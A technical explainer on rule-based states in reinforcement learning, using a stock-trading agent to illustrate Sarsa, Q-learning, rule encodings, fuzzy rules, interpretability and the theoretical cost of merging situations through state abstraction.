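# Rule-based states in reinforcement learning: what they make readable and what they cost

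## Background: learned values, states and rules

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Researchers have used it to play Go and video games and to control robots. To choose an action, the agent needs a description of its situation, called the state. In most recent systems the state is a list of raw numbers or a set of features that a neural network learns during training. A rule-based state instead consists of if-conditions that a person can read, such as "the price has risen three days running", each true or false at a given moment. The agent then learns how good each action is when particular conditions hold.

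Interest in readable agents comes largely from fields where people are accountable for decisions. Caillière and Museux's French survey of rule-following agents, *État de l’art de l’apprentissage par renforcement de politiques déclaratives*, uses air traffic control as its example. A support tool finds aircraft on conflicting courses using geometry and a model of flight, and a learned component then proposes a type of remedy (a change of speed, heading or altitude). The controller works under explicit, internationally standardised procedures and has to connect the proposal to them, so it isn't enough for the proposal to look sensible.

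### A trading agent

Suppose an agent trades a single share. Every evening it receives an observation: recent closing prices, trading volume, and whether it owns the share. It has three actions: buy, hold and sell. After each action it receives a single number as its reward. Here the reward is the profit or loss in euros on the day the agent sells and zero on every other day, ignoring trading fees.

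An agent receives observations from its environment and chooses actions based on a state, which is its description of the situation. Two agents can receive the same prices, and one may keep all of them as its state while the other keeps only whether the price rose. The standard mathematical model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that gives the reward. The agent knows neither function at the start. The model assumes that the state contains everything about the past that is relevant to what comes next, which is called the Markov assumption. Real markets violate this assumption because no trader sees the intentions of all the others, and theorists call such a process partially observable.

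The policy is the agent's mapping from states to actions. A good policy maximises the sum of future rewards, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a €10 profit counts as €10 if the current action produces it and as about €6.56 if it arrives four actions later.

Buying the share never earns anything on the day itself. Any gain depends on a possible later sale, so the agent needs a second quantity besides the reward. The action value Q(s,a) is the discounted future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Once the agent has good action values, it compares those for buy, hold and sell in the current state and takes the action with the highest value. During training it also acts at random, perhaps one time in ten, because it would otherwise never find out whether actions that looked poor at first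 are better than they seemed.

### How the agent learns the values

Temporal-difference (TD) learning corrects each estimate using the next one, so the agent can learn during a series of trades instead of waiting until the series ends and averaging the results. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of True Online TD(λ)* (2015), the agent reaches good estimates quickly because it bootstraps, meaning that it builds estimates on other estimates.

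Sarsa is the TD method that matters most for what follows. Its name spells out the five things it uses: the state s, the action a, the reward r, the next state s′ and the next action a′. From these the agent computes the TD error:

δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The first two terms are a fresh estimate of what action a was worth, and the last term is the old estimate. The agent then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one:

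Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

The step size α is a small fraction. Suppose the agent owns the share and its estimate for holding is 2.0. It holds and receives no reward. The next evening it decides to sell, and its estimate for selling in the new state is 3.0. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 3.0 − 2.0 = 0.7, and with α = 0.1, the estimate for holding rises from 2.0 to 2.07.

Sarsa with a table of values provably converges to the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, gradually stops acting at random and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate. The proof relies on the Markov assumption, which may not hold when a short list of rules defines the state, because the rules leave out most of the observation.

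One-step Sarsa learns slowly when rewards come late. Suppose the agent buys on Monday, holds for three days, and sells on Friday for a profit of €10, which ends the trading episode. All its estimates start at zero, and each day counts as a different state. On Friday the error is 10, and the estimate for selling rises by 1. The estimate for buying on Monday stays at zero, even though there would have been no profit without the purchase. It first rises the fifth time the agent goes through the same week.

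Eligibility traces repair this. The agent keeps a second number e(s,a) for each pair of state and action, a trace of how recently it visited that pair. The trace goes up by 1 at each visit and shrinks by the factor γλ at every step, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Each error now corrects all the pairs at once, in proportion to their traces:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδe(s,a), for every s and a

With γ and λ both at 0.9, each trace shrinks to 0.81 of its value each day. After a single week, Friday's sale still gains 1, Thursday's decision to hold gains 0.81, and Monday's purchase gains about 0.43. This method, called Sarsa(λ), is the same as the one-step method when λ is 0 and close to waiting for the final outcome when λ is near 1.

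Q-learning, the best-known alternative, differs from Sarsa in one term. The agent uses the value of the best action in the next state, whether or not it goes on to take that action:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)), with the maximum over all actions a′

This small change alters what the learned values mean. In a standard test, the agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and it moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off while exploring. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge, because its values take the agent's random moves into account. Anyone inspecting an agent through its values needs to know which algorithm produced them, because Sarsa values describe the policy the agent followed during training, whereas Q-learning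 values describe a policy without the random moves.

### Why the values are hard to read

With only a few states, the agent can keep its values in a table that has a row for each state and a column for each action. Anyone can then see that the agent bought because "buy" had the largest value in the row. But the table grows quickly as states include more detail. If a state records the price moves of the last five days, each sorted into one of ten bands, and whether the agent owns the share, there are 200,000 states and, with three actions, 600,000 values. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and no program will ever visit more than a tiny fraction of them.

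For problems of this size, engineers usually replace the table with a neural network that takes in the observation and computes a value for each action. The network can give sensible values for situations that were not in its training, and the field's large successes depend on this. But each value comes out of several layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and a single weight contributes to the values of many situations. A person can print out all the weights, but usually none corresponds to "the price is rising". *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Glanois, Weng and colleagues, 2021) lists this opacity first among the weaknesses of such agents, before their need for large amounts of data and their tendency to fail outside their training environment.

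The table with 600,000 entries is unreadable for another reason. Every entry has a plain meaning, but there are too many to take in. Glanois and colleagues describe the difference with two terms from earlier work on interpretability. A model is decomposable if a person can understand each of its parts (the inputs, the parameters and the calculation), and simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation unaided. The big table is decomposable but far from simulatable. A very deep decision tree is not simulatable either, while a neural network with only a few hidden units might be. So whether people can read a model depends at least as much on its size as on its form.

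Caillière and Museux observe that a table of action values is already a set of rules, since each row amounts to "if the state is this, take that action". The table above would make 200,000 rules, each of them clear. They question the common belief that rule-based systems are readable by nature, and name several ways in which rules can be hard to read. A condition may have too many terms. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and suspect that the limit depends on the reader's expertise. There may also be too many rules, or the rules may nest, so that the conclusion of one appears among the conditions of another and the reader has to follow a chain.

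Caillière and Museux knew of no study that compared rule-learning techniques on both performance and readability, and they note that interpretability has no agreed mathematical definition. Vincent Margot and George Luta have proposed a score for sets of classification rules, a weighted sum of the rules' accuracy, their stability from one run to the next, and their shortness. The score works on finished rule sets, and it is unclear how to use it while an agent is still learning. Claims that one agent is "more interpretable" than another therefore often rest on a count of rules or terms, or on how an example looks.

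### What a rule is, and what people use it for

A rule is a condition on the observation, usually several tests joined by "and". If t₁ to tₖ are the tests and o is the observation, then

c(o) = t₁(o) ∧ t₂(o) ∧ … ∧ tₖ(o)

and the rule is true only when every test is true. For the trading agent, a rule might be: the price has risen three days running, and volume is above its monthly average, and the agent does not own the share. Some systems use fuzzy logic, in which "volume is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Ordinary Boolean rules allow only true and false.

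The word "rule" covers quite different uses of such conditions. One use is to describe the state. When the condition is true, the agent is in the situation it describes, and the agent keeps learned values for buying, holding and selling in that situation. The rule doesn't specify which of these to do. If buying after three rising days loses money, the value of buying falls and the agent stops buying in that situation, but the rule doesn't change.

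A designer can also use the condition to prescribe an action, as in "if the price has risen three days running, then buy". The rule is then all or part of the policy, and learning means changing the rules or their conclusions. Learning classifier systems, an old family of methods, fall between this use and the descriptive one. In later versions, each rule has the form "if this state, then this action, with this predicted reward", and a genetic algorithm produces new rules from the ones that predict well.

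Rules can also summarise a policy that already exists in another form. In post-hoc extraction, an engineer trains a neural network, records what it does, and fits rules that imitate it. The rules may be easy to read, but the network still makes the decisions, so the reader needs to know how often the two agree.

Only the descriptive use of rules yields a rule-based state. The descriptive and prescriptive uses overlap somewhat, because each row in a table of values over rules can be rewritten as a prescription, such as "if this rule holds, the agent buys." But the table also includes the values of the actions the agent passed over, which a prescription alone omits, so a reader can see whether buying was valued much higher than holding or only slightly higher.

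Glanois and colleagues divide interpretable reinforcement learning into interpretable inputs, interpretable models of the environment and its rewards, and interpretable decision-making. Rule-based states belong with the inputs. If an agent feeds its rules into a large neural network, people can read its inputs but not its decisions. Making the decisions readable too requires a table or a short weighted sum over the rules. Glanois and colleagues argue that people can hardly understand the decisions without first understanding the inputs, and even a short, simple formula does not count as decomposable if its features are obscure and heavily engineered.

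They distinguish interpretability, a property of the model itself, from explainability, which is something a person or a second program does to a model afterwards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and instead sorts methods by what they explain (a whole policy, a sequence of steps or a single action) and how they explain it. Rules that prescribe actions come under interpretable policies, where Saulières finds 12 works, four with fuzzy rules and eight with rules in first-order logic. Rules fitted to a finished policy are classed separately as surrogate models. Only two works of that kind use rules, while 17 use decision trees. Readable states fall under a third heading, human-readable decision processes, which has 49 works. These include papers on readable reward functions, on objects and their relations, and on grouping raw states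 into clusters. Saulières has no separate group for agents that learn values over if-conditions. The evidence on rule-based states is therefore scattered, and much of it comes from papers whose main aim was something else.

### What the rules may cost

Readable inputs are easier to inspect, and Glanois and colleagues also expect them to speed up learning and improve transfer to new tasks, because they are usually fewer and more structured than raw data. However, they note that hand-designed symbols adapt poorly when the task changes and work poorly in noisy, complex environments. Using such symbols could therefore reduce accuracy, slow learning and require more upkeep.

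Accuracy suffers when a rule lumps together situations that need different actions. If the price rises three days in a row before both a crash and a boom, an agent that sees only this rule must act the same way in both cases. Theorists call treating distinct situations as one state "state abstraction", and it can do no harm or a great deal, depending on which situations the rules merge. Caillière and Museux describe a tradeoff between having more rules, which makes it more likely that one fits a particular situation, and having general rules, which keep the set small but err by covering cases they should not.

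Rule-based states could speed up learning or slow it down. An agent with 20 states visits each one far more often than an agent with 200,000, so its value estimates should settle sooner. But if the agent has to discover its rules during training, that search also requires experience, and changing a rule can make the values learned under the old version misleading.

The last drawback, rule maintenance, is the work of writing, checking, correcting and removing rules over the life of a system. People have to decide, for example, that three rising days matter and four do not, and notice when the market changes and that rule no longer holds. Average reward over test episodes does not measure this work.

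## How rules become states that a learner can use

Each evening the trading agent can test its rules against the day's observation and get a list of true and false answers. Sarsa and Q-learning need a state to attach values to, and a designer can build one from that list in three basic ways: a pattern table, an ordered list or a weighted sum. The choice determines how many values the agent has to learn and which situations share them. Take three rules:

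- Rule 1: the price is below its monthly average.
- Rule 2: trading volume is above its monthly average.
- Rule 3: the price rose today.

### Three encodings

In a pattern table, every combination of true and false answers is a separate state. Three rules give eight combinations, and the agent keeps a value for buying, holding and selling in each. With k rules there are up to 2ᵏ states, so every added rule can double the table. Ten rules give up to 1,024 states and twenty give up to 1,048,576. An agent that trades on 250 evenings a year for ten years sees only 2,500 evenings, so with twenty rules it could visit at most about 0.24 per cent of that table. Some combinations can never occur, which reduces the number of states a little. For example, "the price has risen three days running" cannot be true while "the price rose today" is false, so those two rules alone eliminate a quarter of the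 patterns.

The designer ranks the rules in an ordered list, and the agent takes the first true rule as its state. If no rule is true, it uses a default state. A list of k rules gives k + 1 states, so ten rules give 11. The number of states stays small because the agent ignores every rule after the first true one. With ten rules, the first state covers 512 of the 1,024 possible patterns of true and false rules, and the second covers 256.

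The ranking makes no difference when no two rules can be true at once. *A risk-constrained SARSA–FIS hybrid decision architecture with adaptive exploration control* (Fat, Moengin and colleagues, 2026) gives a Sarsa agent for the pound–dollar exchange rate three states. The price is more than 20 pips (0.0020 dollars) below a moving average, within 20 pips of it, or more than 20 pips above it. Exactly one of these is always true, so the pattern table and the ordered list would give the same states.

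In a weighted sum, each rule becomes a number xᵢ, which is 1 when the rule is true and 0 when it is false. The agent keeps one weight per rule for each action and adds up the weights of the true rules:

Q(s,a) = w₁(a)x₁ + w₂(a)x₂ + … + wₖ(a)xₖ

With twenty rules and three actions, the sums need 60 weights, while the full pattern table would need more than three million values. Such sums are also common outside reinforcement learning, where they are called additive rule ensembles. *Better Short than Greedy* (2021) defines each rule as a function that equals a number w when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. These ensembles learn from examples with known answers. The trading agent has none, so it has to fit its weights to TD targets, which change as it learns.

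The TD update is the same whichever encoding the designer picks, which is why algorithms such as Sarsa-rb(λ) and rule-based Q-learning have familiar names. Sarsa-rb(λ) uses rules fixed beforehand, and rule-based Q-learning uses rules found during training.

### One evening's experience

The encodings differ in how widely the agent generalizes from a single experience. For this calculation only, suppose the agent may buy a share every evening and its reward is the change in the share price, in euros, by the next evening.

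Tonight the price is below its monthly average, volume is high, and the price did not rise, so rules 1 and 2 are true. The agent buys. By the next evening the price has risen by €1 and is above its monthly average, and volume is still high. Rules 2 and 3 are now true, and the agent chooses to buy again. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the step size α is 0.1, and λ is 0.

With the weighted sum, let the three weights for buying start at 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. Then:

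Q(s, buy) = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

Q(s′, buy) = 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1

δ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.6 = 0.49

The agent adds αδ = 0.049 to the weight of each rule that was true when it bought. The weight of rule 1 becomes 0.449 and the weight of rule 2 becomes 0.249. Rule 3 was false, so its weight stays at −0.1. The weights for holding and selling do not change either.

Suppose the other two encodings start from the same estimates, 0.6 for tonight and 0.1 for tomorrow, so the error is again 0.49. In the pattern table, the value of buying in the row "rules 1 and 2 true, rule 3 false" rises to 0.649, and no other row changes. In the ordered list, with the rules in the order 1, 2, 3, tonight's state is "rule 1" and tomorrow's is "rule 2". The value of buying in the state "rule 1" also rises to 0.649, but that state covers four of the eight patterns.

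The table lists the change in the estimated value of buying for every possible situation.

| Rules that are true | Pattern table | Ordered list | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (tonight) | +0.049 | +0.049 | +0.098 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | +0.049 | +0.098 |
| 1 only | 0 | +0.049 | +0.049 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | +0.049 | +0.049 |
| 2 only | 0 | 0 | +0.049 |
| 2 and 3 (tomorrow) | 0 | 0 | +0.049 |
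| 3 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One purchase changes six of the eight estimates under the weighted sum, including the one for tomorrow's situation, where the agent has not yet seen how buying turns out. If high volume is good for buyers in every kind of market, the agent needs much less experience to learn this. But if it is good only when the price is low, the agent has learned something false about the other cases and will need more experience to correct it. The pattern table never spreads errors this way, but the agent has to learn every row from scratch. Theorists have bounded the error that merging can cause.

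Tonight's estimate rose by 0.098 under the weighted sum, twice as much as under the other encodings, because two rules were true and the weight of each received a full correction. With ten true rules, the estimate would move by the whole error. With more than twenty, it would overshoot by more than the original error, so the error would grow. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, 1996) divides the step size by the number of true features, which in this example would raise each weight by 0.0245 and the estimate by 0.049.

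Sutton used this step size for tile coding, an older form of the weighted sum. Tile coding lays several overlapping grids over the observation, which falls into exactly one cell, or tile, of each grid. An action's value is the sum of those tiles' weights. A tile is a rule made of ranges, such as "position between 0.2 and 0.4 and speed between 0 and 0.1". Some of Sutton's grids ignore part of the observation, which makes their tiles shorter rules. The number of true tiles always equals the number of grids, so the divisor never changes. With hand-written rules, two may be true for one observation and nine for another, so the designer has to divide by a changing count or accept uneven steps.

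Eligibility traces raise a similar problem when λ is above 0. A rule such as "The price is below its monthly average" can stay true for weeks. If the agent keeps choosing the same action and the trace grows by 1 every evening, then with γλ = 0.81 it approaches 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Near that limit, each new error moves the rule's weight more than five times as far as it would with a trace of 1. Replacing traces, one of the two variants Sutton describes, reset the trace to 1 at each visit instead of adding 1.

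### Overlaps, contradictions and gaps

The rules people write usually overlap. In a pattern table, overlap only makes the table larger, because every combination of true rules has its own row. An ordered list uses the first true rule, so the designer has to put the rules in the right order. Suppose a fourth rule reads "the price is below its monthly average and volume is above its monthly average". If it comes after rule 1, it can never be the first true rule, because rule 1 is true whenever the fourth rule is. The agent then never enters the fourth rule's state or updates that state's values. Exceptions therefore have to come before the general rules they qualify.

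When several rules hold at once, the weighted sum adds their weights, which assumes that each rule contributes the same amount whatever else is true. Suppose buying is worth 1 when the price is low and volume is high, 0 when only the price is low, and −1 when only volume is high. The last two cases require weights of 0 and −1. These add up to −1, but the first case requires 1, so no pair of weights fits all three. In slides for a University of Alberta course, Machado lists this inability to represent interactions as a weakness of naive linear methods.

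The usual fix is to add a rule for the combination. An example in the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* has separate features for "damaged, with a prize ahead" and "not damaged, with a prize ahead", so the prize can have a different weight in each case. But n rules have 2ⁿ possible combinations, and adding a rule for each would make the set of rules as large as the pattern table.

Geramifard, Doshi and colleagues (2011), in *Online Discovery of Feature Dependencies*, add combinations only where the errors persist. Whenever two features are true together, their algorithm adds the absolute TD error to a running total for that pair. On the evening above, the total for "rule 1 and rule 2" would grow by 0.49. Once the total passes the designer's threshold, the pair becomes a new feature. Its starting weight is the sum of the two old weights, here 0.449 + 0.249 = 0.698, so adding it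 changes no estimate. From then on, the agent uses only the combination's weight when both rules are true, and it uses rule 1's own weight only when rule 2 is false. If the algorithm went on to add every combination, exactly one feature would apply in each situation, and the weighted sum would have become a pattern table. A designer can also stop anywhere between these two encodings.

*Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Many Sensors and Actuators* (2011) describes another way of learning with overlapping rules. Each "partial rule" tests only some of the sensors and has its own estimate of the whole value, unlike a weight in a sum, which contributes only part of the value. Each rule also has an estimate of its own error, which the learner can use to choose between overlapping rules. When every rule tests all the sensors and specifies all the motors, the method reduces to Q-learning with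 a table.

Only rules that prescribe actions can strictly contradict each other. Rules 1 and 3 can both be true, and neither recommends an action. Their learned weights for buying may have opposite signs (0.4 and −0.1 before the update), but adding them gives a single value, 0.3. Prescriptive rules have no such built-in way to resolve conflicts. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) extracts rules from the recorded behaviour of a trained agent, and each rule either recommends or advises against an action. In the game PAC-Man, one rule is to avoid action 0 when feature 62 is 0, and another is to take action 0 when feature 62 and three other features are all 1. These two can never conflict, since feature 62 cannot be both 0 and 1. But the method learns rules separately for each action and each kind of advice, so other pairs may well conflict, and someone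 then has to decide which rule takes priority.

A gap is a situation in which no rule is true. The pattern table assigns gaps to the row where every answer is "false", and the ordered list assigns them to its default state. Every situation then has a state, but this one state may include a quiet market, a crash and a boom, which the agent has to treat alike.

Gaps do more damage in a weighted sum without a default. When no rule is true, every action has a value of zero, so the agent picks one at random and has no weight to correct afterwards. However often it enters the gap, it learns nothing about it. The gap also distorts the values of the situations that lead to it. In Sutton's algorithm, the end of an episode has a value of zero because no features are true there, and the learner treats a gap the same way. A purchase that leads into a gap therefore gets no credit for any profit made after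 it.

The simplest remedy for situations that no rule covers is to add a rule that is always true. Its weight enters every sum, so the agent learns it from all situations. If the added rule is instead true only when all the others are false, the agent learns its weight only from uncovered situations, which makes it easier to interpret. Learning classifier systems fill gaps through a "covering" step, described by Caillière and Museux, which creates a rule to match the current situation whenever no existing rule does.

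A designer can measure the problem by coverage, the share of situations in which at least one rule is true. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* instead defines coverage as how often a single rule is true. High coverage in either sense is weak evidence of quality, because a rule like "the price is above zero" is true in every situation and so can't help a learner tell them apart.

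### Graded truth

Rule 2 switches from false to true at the monthly average, so an evening with volume 1 per cent below the average and one with volume 1 per cent above it are different states, although the market has hardly changed. Fuzzy rules replace this switch with a gradual change. A designer might define "volume is high" as false up to the monthly average and fully true from one and a half times the average, with the degree of truth rising linearly from 0 to 1 in between. At 1.2 times the average, the statement is then true to degree 0.4.

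Caillière and Museux describe how a fuzzy system works. A membership function turns each measurement into a degree of truth, and the system combines the degrees for a rule's tests into the strength of the rule. Often the strength is the smallest of these degrees, so a rule whose two tests have degrees 0.8 and 0.4 has strength 0.4. If the rules prescribe actions, the system then combines those actions into one, for example by averaging them with the rules' strengths as weights.

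A rule-based state needs only the rules' strengths, and each xᵢ in the weighted sum can be any number from 0 to 1. If rule 1 is fully true, rule 2 is true to the degree 0.4 and rule 3 is false, the original weights give a value for buying of 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48. The agent also scales its corrections by these degrees. With the same reward and the same estimate of 0.1 for the next evening, the error is 0.61, so the weight of rule 1 rises by 0.061 and that of rule 2 by about 0.024. Estimates now change smoothly with volume, and neighbouring rules can both be partly true where Boolean rules would leave a gap.

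Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1995), in *Reinforcement Learning with Soft State Aggregation*, worked out the same idea for states that merge several situations. Each situation s belongs to a cluster x with probability P(x|s), and its value is the average of the cluster values, weighted by those probabilities:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(x|s) Q(x,a), summed over all clusters x

The pattern table and the ordered list are the special case in which every situation belongs to one cluster with probability 1. Singh and colleagues proved that Q-learning converges in this setting if the probabilities stay fixed and the agent follows a fixed policy that keeps trying every action in every situation. But the values it converges to depend on that policy, unlike when every situation has its own row. Two agents with identical rules and identical markets can therefore learn different values because they explored differently,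 and someone comparing their tables might not find the reason in the rules.

Fuzzy rules are also harder to read, because several are usually partly true at once. In a trading system, they may not even describe the market. Fat and colleagues add 27 fuzzy rules to their agent, which grade the value of the current state, the predicted value of the next state and the latest reward as low, moderate or high. One rule amounts to "if the current value is high, the predicted value is low and the reward is high, then sell". This is easy to follow but includes no information about prices. A reader can learn about the market only from the three price zones that Sarsa uses as states.

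### What a reader sees

A pattern table contains rows such as "price low, volume high, no rise today: buy 0.65, hold 0.40, sell −0.20". Each row can be read on its own, but there are a great many rows, and many are based on only a few visits or none. A column showing the number of visits would help, because a value of 0.65 after three visits deserves little trust.

An ordered list of rules reads like a set of instructions, such as "If the price is below its monthly average, buy. Otherwise, if volume is above its monthly average, hold." Each rule applies only when all the rules before it are false, so the value next to the second rule is the value of holding when volume is high and the price is not low. A reader who quotes a rule from the middle of the list by itself will misstate what the agent learned. Moving a rule also changes which situations belong to the states it passes, so their old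 values no longer apply.

The weighted sum has the smallest display, with one row per rule and one column per action. It also invites misreading. Suppose the weights after the update are these:

| Rule | Buy | Hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1: price below monthly average | 0.449 | 0.5 |
| 2: volume above monthly average | 0.249 | −0.1 |
| 3: price rose today | −0.1 | 0.2 |

Tonight, with rules 1 and 2 true, buying is worth 0.698 and holding 0.4, so the agent buys. It does so because of rule 2, which favours buying by 0.349. Rule 1, that the price is low, has the largest weight in the "buy" column, so a reader could easily mistake it for the reason, but it adds slightly more to holding than to buying. To explain a choice, the reader has to compare the actions rule by rule, because the largest weights may have nothing to do with it.

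An action's value also depends on the other rules, so a rule's weight is not the value of the action when that rule is true. Rule 2 has a weight of 0.249 for buying, but the value of buying on evenings with high volume ranges from 0.149 to 0.698, depending on the other two rules. If two rules are always true together, only the sum of their weights affects the agent's behaviour, and the separate weights have no meaning. Weights of 0.4 and 0.2 work exactly as well as 3.0 and −2.4. Each correction changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them stays what it was before training. Rules that usually coincide have a milder form of this problem, and people who write down everything they know about a market will produce many such rules.

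A sum of rule weights is easier to check when it has few terms. *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2024) treats balancing accuracy against complexity as the goal of learning such ensembles, and it looks for general rules that each reduce the error substantially, so that fewer are needed. By contrast, Sutton used tile coding with 48 overlapping grids and 18,648 tiles in all for a simulated two-link robot that swings like a gymnast on a high bar. Each tile is a condition on a few angles and speeds, and a person could read any one of them. But to check why the robot pushed one way at a given moment, they would have to add up 48 weights for each of its three actions.

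## What theory says is lost when rules merge situations

The fewer rules an agent has, the more situations look identical to it. The smallest case in which this reduces the agent's reward has two places and two actions. The agent starts in either place with equal probability, goes left or right, and then the episode ends. Going left earns a reward of 1 in the first place and 0 in the second, and going right earns the reverse.

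Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two places, and going left earns a reward of 1 in one place and 0 in the other, while going right does the opposite. If every rule has the same truth value in both places, the agent has only one state, in which Q(left) and Q(right) are both 0.5. It earns 0.5 on average whatever it does, and more training only makes its estimates of the two values more precise. Adding a rule that is true in only one of the places gives the agent two states. In each state one action is worth 1 and the other 0, so the agent can earn 1 every time by choosing the better action.

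This is aliasing, the merging of situations that need different actions, and it is hard to spot in a table of values. The merged row shows a tie between the actions, so a reader could easily conclude that the choice doesn't matter, when it decides whether the reward is 0 or 1. A column for the spread of the rewards would help a little, because aliased rewards jump between 0 and 1. But the rewards of a fair coin toss do too, and no rule could predict those.

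### When merging is harmless

Walsh, Li and Littman list five kinds of merging in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, taken from a general theory they published in 2006. Each kind requires the merged situations to have something in common. The table shows how each kind affects planning (computing the best policy from known probabilities and rewards) and Q-learning (learning from experience alone).

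| What merged situations have in common | Planning on the merged states | Q-learning on the merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and probabilities of reaching each merged state | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Finds an optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
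| A best action and its value | Finds an optimal policy | Values may never settle, but the highest one still marks a best action |
| A best action only | Can find a worse policy | Can converge to a worse policy |

Conditions lower in the table are weaker, so they allow more merging. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which a situation consists of a position (x and y), a colour and a counter. Merging by optimal action values lets the agent ignore the counter. Merging by the best action and its value lets it ignore the colour too. Merging by the best action alone leaves only x, and planning with x alone gives a worse policy.

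This last kind can fail even though the agent needs the same action in all the situations it has merged. Jong and Stone (2005) give an example in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*. An agent makes two moves, each time choosing between actions A and B. On the first move, A gives a reward of 0 and leads to a good situation, while B gives 1 and leads to a poor one. In the good situation, both actions give 3. In the poor one, A gives 0 and B gives 1. B is therefore a best action in both, so a designer might merge them. Both first moves then lead to the same state, and B gives more immediate reward, so the agent learns to start with B. It collects a total reward of 2 instead of 3.

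The mistake happens one step before the merged state. Someone who audits the merged row will find a correct recommendation there.

Experts who write rules are likely to merge situations in this way. A trader who says "I would buy in both of these cases" has told us only that the best action is the same. If buying gains €1 in one case and €10 in the other, the merged state hides the difference from an agent that could have steered towards the second. It is safer to ask the trader whether buying, holding and selling would each be worth the same in both cases, but that is much harder to answer.

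### What approximate merging can cost

Two situations seldom have exactly equal values, and a designer who wanted to check would often have to solve the whole problem first. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give both reasons for replacing equality with similarity. Suppose that, whenever two situations are merged, the optimal values of each action differ by at most ε. The agent finds the best policy for the merged states and follows it in the original problem. Then, from any situation s, its loss is bounded:

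V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)²

V\*(s) is the discounted reward that the best possible policy earns from s, and V(s) is what the agent earns. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ). The ε condition covers every action, including those the agent would never take. The bound holds for any weighting of the situations within a merged state. It assumes that the agent has solved the merged problem exactly, so errors from limited experience are additional.

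The proof has three steps, shown here with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. First, the optimal values in the merged problem differ from the true ones by at most ε/(1 − γ), here 0.1, because small differences accumulate over future steps. Second, the agent may overestimate the value of its chosen action by 0.1 and underestimate that of the best one by 0.1, so it loses at most 0.2 from a single choice. Third, it can make such a mistake at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. This is a fifth of the highest possible value, which is 10.

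With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, the bound is 0.02/0.0001 = 200. No policy can earn more than 100, so the bound is uninformative. Any such bound is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Those are 0.5 per cent and 0.005 per cent of the highest possible value. Agents that plan far ahead need a γ near 1, but few designers could guarantee that their rules merge only situations whose values agree to within 0.005 per cent of the maximum.

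An empty bound doesn't mean that the rules are bad. In the first two-place example, ε is 1 and γ can be 0 because there is only one decision, so the bound allows a loss of 2 even though the agent can lose at most 1. An agent that always goes left loses nothing in the first place and 1 in the second, or 0.5 on average. The bound is higher because it has to hold for the worst situation in the worst problem that fits the description.

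A designer might prefer to compare rewards and transition probabilities, which are easier to estimate than optimal values. Abel and colleagues also give a bound for this approach, but it grows with the number of original situations. With 10,000 situations and γ = 0.9, it is informative only if ε is below about 0.0000006. Theorists are still looking for more usable conditions. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), for example, bases its framework on a linear relationship between the value functions of the original and merged processes.

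### What changes when the agent has to learn

The bound applies to an agent that already knows the merged problem. An agent that learns by temporal-difference (TD) methods faces a further problem, because its own behaviour affects which situations it encounters.

In a variant of the two-place example, the episode continues after each move. Going left always takes the agent to the second place, and going right always takes it to the first. The rewards are unchanged. With a rule that separates the places, the agent alternates between left and right and receives a reward of 1 at every step.

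Without that rule, the reward for going left is 1 if the agent last went right and 0 if it last went left. The state does not include the previous move, so the Markov assumption fails. In a larger problem, the next state also depends on how the agent arrived, as well as on which rules are true now.

Suppose the agent goes left nine times in ten, and set γ to 0 so that each action's value is its average immediate reward. The agent spends nine tenths of its time in the second place, where going left earns no reward, so it learns Q(left) = 0.1 and Q(right) = 0.9. It then switches to going right nine times in ten, which puts it mostly in the first place, and the two values swap. The agent keeps switching because, under each policy, the learned value is higher for the action the other policy prefers. Under both policies it earns an average of 0.18 per step, less than it would get by choosing with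 a coin toss.

The failure of the Markov assumption does not by itself cause this. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) proves that an agent can find an optimal policy by treating merged states as a Markov process, even when they are not one, if the optimal action values are the same across all the situations it merges. If those values are nearly the same, the policy is nearly optimal. In the two-place example, the optimal action values differ by 1.

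The values depend on how often the agent visits each merged situation, as in the soft aggregation of Singh and colleagues. Their policy was fixed, but Sarsa changes its policy as it learns, so the values it is moving towards also change. In *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region*, Gordon works out the worst case when action values are weighted sums of features. His analysis also covers pattern tables and ordered lists, because each of their states can count as one feature.

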